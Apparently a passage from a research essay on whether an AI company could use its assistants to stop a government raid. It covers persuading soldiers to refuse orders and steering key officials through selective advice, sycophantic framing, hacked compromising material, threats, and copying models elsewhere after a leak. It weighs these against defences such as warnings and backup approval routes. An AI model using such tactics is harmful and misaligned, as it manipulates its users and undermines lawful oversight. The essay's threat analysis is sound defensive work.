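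Signing a petition takes almost no effort. The first experiment also let participants raise money for the cause by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. The AI added an average of 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. An AI with so little effect on clicking seems unlikely to persuade people to risk a court-martial for a cause.

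In the earlier formula, a chatbot that convinces a soldier an order is wrong raises m, his guilt at obeying. Even if m rises a great deal, it could still weigh less with him than the prospect of prison for refusing.

### An example with 100 soldiers

Suppose an AI company wants a unit of 100 soldiers to refuse an order to secure its data centre. The table shows the soldiers' progress through four steps, which depends on when they talk to the company's AI. It includes only refusals that the AI causes.

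| Step | Share who get this far | Ten months before | One month before | Night before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a real conversation with the AI about the dispute | 30% (assumed) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Move to the company's side | 21% (measured, on basic income) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Still hold that view when the order comes | 14% after ten months, 40% after one (both measured, on policy questions); 100% overnight (assumed) | 0.9 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
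| Refuse despite the risk of prosecution | 10% (assumed) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Using the measured figures in the table also requires assumptions. The 21% comes from American voters discussing a payment that few of them had strong views about, so applying it to soldiers assumes that they would be as easy to persuade about a military order. The 14% and 40% are the shares of an average change in score that remained, so using them here assumes that the same shares of persuaded people would stay persuaded.

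On these numbers, even a well-timed campaign produces less than one refusal per unit. If the AI reached 80 soldiers the night before (assumed) and a quarter of those it persuaded were willing to refuse (assumed), about four would refuse. That would rarely stop an operation unless others followed their example. If the AI reached one soldier in 100 (assumed) and only 1% of those it persuaded would refuse (assumed), there would be one refusal across about 500 such units. Nearly all of this range comes from the share of soldiers reached and the share of persuaded soldiers who would refuse, neither of which has been measured for soldiers.

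Shirking is less risky than refusing, so more of the people persuaded would shirk than refuse. If we assume that half of them shirk, about three of the 100 would work slowly or ask for the order in writing.

The petition experiments suggest that the AI could also get people to act without changing their minds. Suppose 20 of the soldiers already dislike the order and the AI talks to 30% of them, or six people. If it gets them to act at the rate measured in the petition experiments, about 20%, then about one of them will do something roughly as risky as signing a petition. That might include asking a lawyer to look at the order again, but it would not include refusing to board the truck.

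### Why a company might do better than this

AI went from losing to professional debaters in 2021 to beating world champions in 2026. The strongest models in Hackenburg's experiments already have successors, and Velez's team was using one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, by August. If persuasion depends on the number of claims a reader can absorb, further progress may be slower, because people will not read any faster. But a better model could choose its claims more carefully, or learn what makes people act as well as agree.

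Companies that supply popular assistants also have an advantage at the first step. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. In the United States, some of those suppliers already serve the people who would receive the order. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, is open to more than 3 million military and civilian staff and contractors. It offers Google's Gemini and, since the end of August 2026, versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A senior official said it had more than 2 million users in one week that September (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

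Older figures for the platform are less reliable. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gave 1.5 million as the number of daily users. But the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, said that about 1.6 million people had used the platform at least once in its first six months, so the earlier figure was probably the total number of users to date.

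Most of these people presumably use the platform for paperwork. Still, a soldier who has asked the same assistant for help every working day for a year may think of it first when an order puzzles him. If the crisis lasted only a day, the company could reach him while the conversation's effect was strongest and before officials had prepared an answer.

### What would get in its way

The government controls much of that access. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon dropped its plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. A company under suspicion would probably lose its place on the platform well before any soldiers moved, leaving only its competitors' assistants. Soldiers might still have the company's app on their own phones, but officers can collect phones before an operation.

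Most people also do not want to talk politics with a chatbot. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (about 1%) were willing to. Soldiers facing a real order would have a stronger reason to talk, so the share among them is probably higher, but nobody knows how much higher.

Commanders could reduce the AI's influence on soldiers who did talk to it by warning them beforehand. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 participants a short warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots' answers may be selective. The warning cut the AI's persuasive effect by about 48%. An officer could read it out in less than a minute. In the 100-soldier example, the same reduction would lower the number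 persuaded from about six to three.

Some warnings work less well. *Just the Facts* found that telling people the AI intended to persuade them made no detectable difference to its effect on conspiracy beliefs. This may be because Orchinik and Rand's warning also gave people a reason to distrust the content, or because political opinions are easier to protect from persuasion than beliefs about facts.

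A company's own AI would have a particular credibility problem when arguing that soldiers should leave the company alone, because they would know without being told that a company facing a raid has an interest in stopping it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct their views on economics. The warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, and the people who received it wrote more and argued back more.

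The government could also reply. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that an AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it could weaken it, but that a later correction reversed the increase. In a raid, the officers would normally speak last, and in person, to soldiers who know them, whereas the humans in Hackenburg's experiments were strangers typing messages. But a correction works only if the company's claims are false. If the AI had pointed out a real flaw in the legal order, a sergeant would find it much harder to answer.

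Military training might make soldiers harder to persuade than voters, but a few questions about the law shifted troops' answers in the UMass survey, so their stated opinions can evidently change.

Several writers also doubt that laboratory results carry over to ordinary life at all. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to these systems, so the effects should be visible if the systems were as persuasive outside experiments as in them. He finds no sign of such effects. Linch (2026), writing for Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar view but stresses that persuasion is much harder to measure than skill at mathematics or hacking. These are reasonable objections to fears about elections, where people can ignore the chatbot, but they apply less well to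 a soldier who turns to one with an urgent question.

On present evidence, conversation alone is unlikely to make many ordinary soldiers refuse orders. It is most likely to work on a unit that already has doubts, still has its phones and hears no convincing explanation from its officers. Persuading one person would matter far more if that person were one of the few officials who have to approve the order.

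An army could test much of this safely. During an exercise, it could let randomly chosen soldiers talk to an AI that argued against a harmless but tedious order, such as moving a camp at night, and then count how many were late, complained or did not turn up. In 2018, NATO researchers lured soldiers from their posts in a similar test, but without a comparison group. An exercise could not reproduce the fear of prison or of firing on fellow citizens, but it would show roughly how many soldiers act on a chatbot's argument when little is at stake.

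## Influence on the few officials an order must pass through

Even a well-timed AI campaign would probably persuade few soldiers to refuse orders, because they would risk prison. An official who decides to wait for better evidence before approving an order risks much less, and if he never approves it, it never reaches the soldiers.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that in a strongly hierarchical government or company "it is sufficient to influence the leaders", who can then influence the people under them. They were thinking of an AI system with its own goals, which might offer a dictator new technology in return for his help. They cite no case of this happening, and they assume that subordinates obey. A leader who wanted soldiers to fight for a company would depend on their obedience, but a leader who only wanted to leave the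 company alone could do nothing. The argument is therefore stronger when the aim is to prevent an order than when it is to have one carried out.

### When six people must all act

Suppose that six people must each act before agents can enter a data centre, perhaps the president, the attorney general, a senior government lawyer, the FBI director, a prosecutor and a judge. Each has a 5% chance of stalling, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all six act is

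0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

If an order must pass through six officials, and each independently has a 95% chance of carrying it out, it fails about one time in four. If the order were controversial enough that each official had a 20% chance of stalling it, it would go through only 26% of the time.

The government can improve its chances by trying two routes at once. While the FBI seeks a warrant, another department could ask the company's cloud provider to suspend its account. If that also needs six people, and nobody is involved in both, the chance that at least one route succeeds is

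1 − (1 − 0.74)² ≈ 93%

A company could respond by concentrating on one official. The table shows the effect of raising that person's chance of stalling from 5% to 50% while everyone else's stays at 5%.

| Government's plan | Nobody influenced | One official influenced |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 74% | 39% |
| Two routes with nobody in common | 93% | 84% |
| Two routes that both need the influenced official | 90% | 47% |

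A second route for issuing an order is a good defence against influence on officials along the first, unless the same person has to approve both. In the United States, that person would often be the president or the attorney general.

Two routes can also depend on the same document. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the Justice Department's lawyers will write an opinion calling the whole operation illegal, and that everyone would then stop. With that risk included, having two routes gives an 84% chance of success and having three gives 88%, but no number of routes can raise the chance above 90%. A company might therefore do better to send its best legal arguments to the few lawyers drafting that opinion than to lobby the cabinet. But relying on one opinion could also help the government, since a favourable one could reassure several nervous officials at once.

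### Experiments with mayors and aid officials

The best evidence that information can change what officials do comes from two experiments in Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran them with the help of a national association of municipalities and reported the results in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021).

In the first, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then use lottery tickets to buy the result of a real study, and on average they offered tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their guess about a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter of the officials did not change their guess.

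The second experiment measured what mayors did. Researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls. In the control group, 32% of towns used such letters, and attending the session raised the chance that a town used them by about 10 percentage points.

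The margin of error is about as large as the effect, so the true figure could be close to zero or about 20 points. The letters were also cheap, uncontroversial and likely to bring in money, so a mayor had little reason to resist them. An official deciding whether to raid a company would hear strong arguments on both sides. The mayors' tax officials also had more accurate beliefs about the letters afterward, even though the session was for the mayors. This supports Bengio and colleagues' claim that influence travels down a hierarchy, at least for practical advice.

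Vivalt and Coville's *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023) looked for errors in how officials interpret evidence. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at development-bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much two hypothetical programmes would raise school enrolment and said how sure they were. They then saw results and estimated again. The results were, at random, better or worse than their first estimates, and had wide, narrow or no margins of error.

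People changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. These biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a perfectly rational person with the same starting beliefs would. Policymakers were no more biased than the others, but they started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

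If security officials have the same biases, they might trust a company's assurance that its systems are under control more than they should, especially if it came with impressive but imprecise test results. Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news among the Brazilian officials they studied, so a company could not rely on officials having it.

In both experiments, officials received honest research from people with no stake in their decisions. The results show that officials can be open to evidence, but not that they would believe a company defending itself.

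### What AI adds to lobbying

Companies have long sent officials arguments and selective advice. AI lets a company do this cheaply for thousands of people, but that adds little when the company needs to reach only six officials, because it can afford excellent human lobbyists for all of them. The 2026 persuasion experiments suggest that an AI would argue better than most professionals, but largely because it would write more, and a busy attorney general would not read that much.

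A company may have a better AI than the officials who must check its arguments. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that build them, and may never be released. A company could use such a system to find the weakest point in the government's legal case, while the government's lawyers had only publicly available systems. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do, which would at least warn officials about this gap.

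Some officials may already be inclined to protect an AI company. In September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for slower AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reports. An official who already thinks this way could oppose shutting down a leading American company because China might overtake the United States, and the company would only have to remind the official of that argument at the right moment.

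### Officials who ask AI for advice

AI could have a more distinctive influence through the briefings officials read. Vivalt and Coville note that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on staff to summarise it. If the staff use a chatbot, its selection of facts can reach a minister who has never used it.

In October 2025, Major General William Taylor, the acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "Chat and I are really close lately". According to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*, he was trying to build models to help with personal decisions that affected his organisation and its readiness. His office then played this down. A spokesman quoted in The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI* said that Taylor did not use AI for personnel, operational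 or command decisions and had only been exploring the tools, including publicly available ones. The two accounts are hard to fully reconcile, but neither suggests that a chatbot changed an order.

Using AI for official documents is more routine, and *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one example. Vincent reports that the versions of ChatGPT and Grok on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform are approved for sensitive but unclassified material. Plans for a raid would presumably be classified, so officials should not discuss them on the platform. But they might still use it to summarise the public evidence about a company, or the law on emergency powers.

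People seem to like AI advice more than they act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI or another person, or decided without advice. The AI was rated more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet the three groups made similar donations. In Hackenburg's experiment, by contrast, an AI that was trying to raise money succeeded. A likely reason is that Maier's AI was there to advise people and had no particular outcome to achieve. If so, a company would make its assistant more dangerous by giving it one.

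An assistant could also encourage delay without anyone intending it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, found that an AI framed its advice to favour what the person was already inclined to do. An official who was nervous about approving a raid might therefore get well-written reasons to wait, though one who was eager might get equally good reasons to go ahead.

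These participants were not officials. A general has lawyers and colleagues to consult and would have to defend his decision afterwards, so he might rely on a chatbot less than they did. But he might rely on it more if he had only an hour to decide and could not reach his lawyers.

### Technology executives in uniform

A company could reach officials through personal ties, without using AI. In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201, a reserve unit of technology executives who advise senior officers part-time. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) named the first four members, who became lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab who used to work at OpenAI.

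Sampson (2026) reports in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit* that the Army swore in three more technology executives in June 2026. Members of the unit serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely. They have helped with munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defences against drones, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. By June 2026, Weil was no longer OpenAI's chief product officer. Harper (2026) reports in *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* that the Navy also wants to commission technology experts directly into its reserve.

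Commissioning tech executives as Army officers raises an obvious worry about conflicts of interest. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) found strong support for the idea among nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides, but nearly all of them criticised how the Army had introduced it. An Army spokesman said the executives were "not senior decision-makers" and would not make purchasing decisions, but the article found almost no system for checking this. The Next Web reports that by 2026 the Army was saying members must recuse themselves from anything affecting their financial interests. Sankar reportedly holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million, so the rule should require him to recuse himself from many matters.

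None of this shows that a member has influenced a decision about enforcing the law against a company, and none of the seven would have to approve a raid. The unit matters because it gives executives regular contact with senior officers. In a crisis, a general who would refer a lobbyist to his staff might take a call from an executive he had worked with for a year. The relationship could also help the government, since an executive who knew the general might warn him that something had gone wrong at the company.

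### Money, jobs and threats

A promise of future work can influence an official even if nobody ties it to a decision. In 2002 Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, negotiated a job with Boeing while overseeing a deal to lease tanker aircraft from the company. She later admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, and said Boeing's employment of her daughter and son-in-law had influenced her. She went to prison for nine months.

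A company facing a raid may also pay an official for information. Leonard Francis, whose firm supplied US Navy ships in Asian ports, bribed a Navy investigator, John Beliveau, to give him files from the investigation into the firm. A day's warning could help an AI company more than an official's refusal to carry out the order, because the company could use the time to copy its models elsewhere.

AI adds little to this kind of corruption. A leading AI company already has money and well-paid jobs to offer, and a bribe leaves the same trail whether a person or an AI arranges it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI could steal funds by hacking, but that would matter mainly if the AI were acting without a company's support.

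AI could make threats of exposure easier. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, bribed judges, politicians and media owners and secretly filmed many of the meetings, which gave him leverage over them. This took a state agency, hidden cameras and years of work. An AI that was good at hacking might collect compromising material much faster, as Bengio and colleagues argue, and could search millions of messages for it. It could also forge evidence, although an official who knew the evidence was false would have more reason to report the threat. AI companies may hold another kind of material, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems. An official who had done so on a personal account might worry about exposure even without being threatened.

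### Replacing or bypassing an official

If one official delays an order, the government can give it to another. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening.

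In the six-person example, suppose the president has time to replace one person who stalls, and the replacement acts. The order then fails only if two or more people stall, so its chance of success rises from 74% to 97%. If a company's influence has given one official a 50% chance of stalling, the order still has an 88% chance of success, compared with 39% without a replacement. Replacing one person therefore helps more than adding a second route, provided somebody notices the delay in time.

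A president who stalls would be hard to override. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to do the job, but they would hesitate to do so just because he wanted more evidence. The president is therefore the most valuable official to influence, though many advisers compete for his attention.

A president can also bypass officials by calling a commander directly, which saves time but makes the order look irregular. South Korea's President Yoon phoned his special forces commander on the night he declared martial law, and the commander judged the order illegal. Soldiers may draw the same conclusion about an order against a company if the attorney general's name is missing from it.

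### Noticing influence and getting other advice

Colleagues may notice an official's odd behavior, but often only after years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, though he spent far more than his salary. An official who stalls an order for a day gives colleagues much less to notice, since he might only ask for another legal review or a second intelligence assessment, as a careful official would. Recording all of officials' contacts with the company would help, because others could check the list in minutes.

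Other agencies and companies can quickly supply different advice. An official can put the same question to all three companies' assistants on GenAI.mil in a few minutes, and the Pentagon says it wants to avoid depending on one supplier. But a rival company has a stake in the decision, because it might gain customers from the shutdown or fear that the government would act against it next. The assistants could also make the same mistake if they relied on the same public reports. A technical agency that had tested the company's systems would be a better source, but the government would have to set up that testing before the crisis.

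Pressure can also backfire when it becomes public. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that trying to persuade the wrong person could reveal part of the plan, although they think an AI might reduce that risk by building trust first or by nudging someone already undecided. In September 2000 a Peruvian television channel broadcast one of Montesinos's own videos, which showed him bribing an opposition congressman. Within days President Alberto Fujimori announced new elections and said he would not run. A bribe or threat from an AI company would give officials clear evidence of bad intent, which they might otherwise lack.

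Exposing influence over an official is more likely to help in a short crisis if the influence is a threat than if it is selective advice. The official can report a threat at once, but selective advice may take months to uncover, and an official who has followed it may sincerely believe he reached the decision himself.

A government could prepare by naming deputies in advance and passing a decision to the next person if an official has not answered within an hour. This would prevent an official from blocking an order by staying silent, though he could still refuse it. But the same rule would help a president who wanted to seize a company unlawfully.
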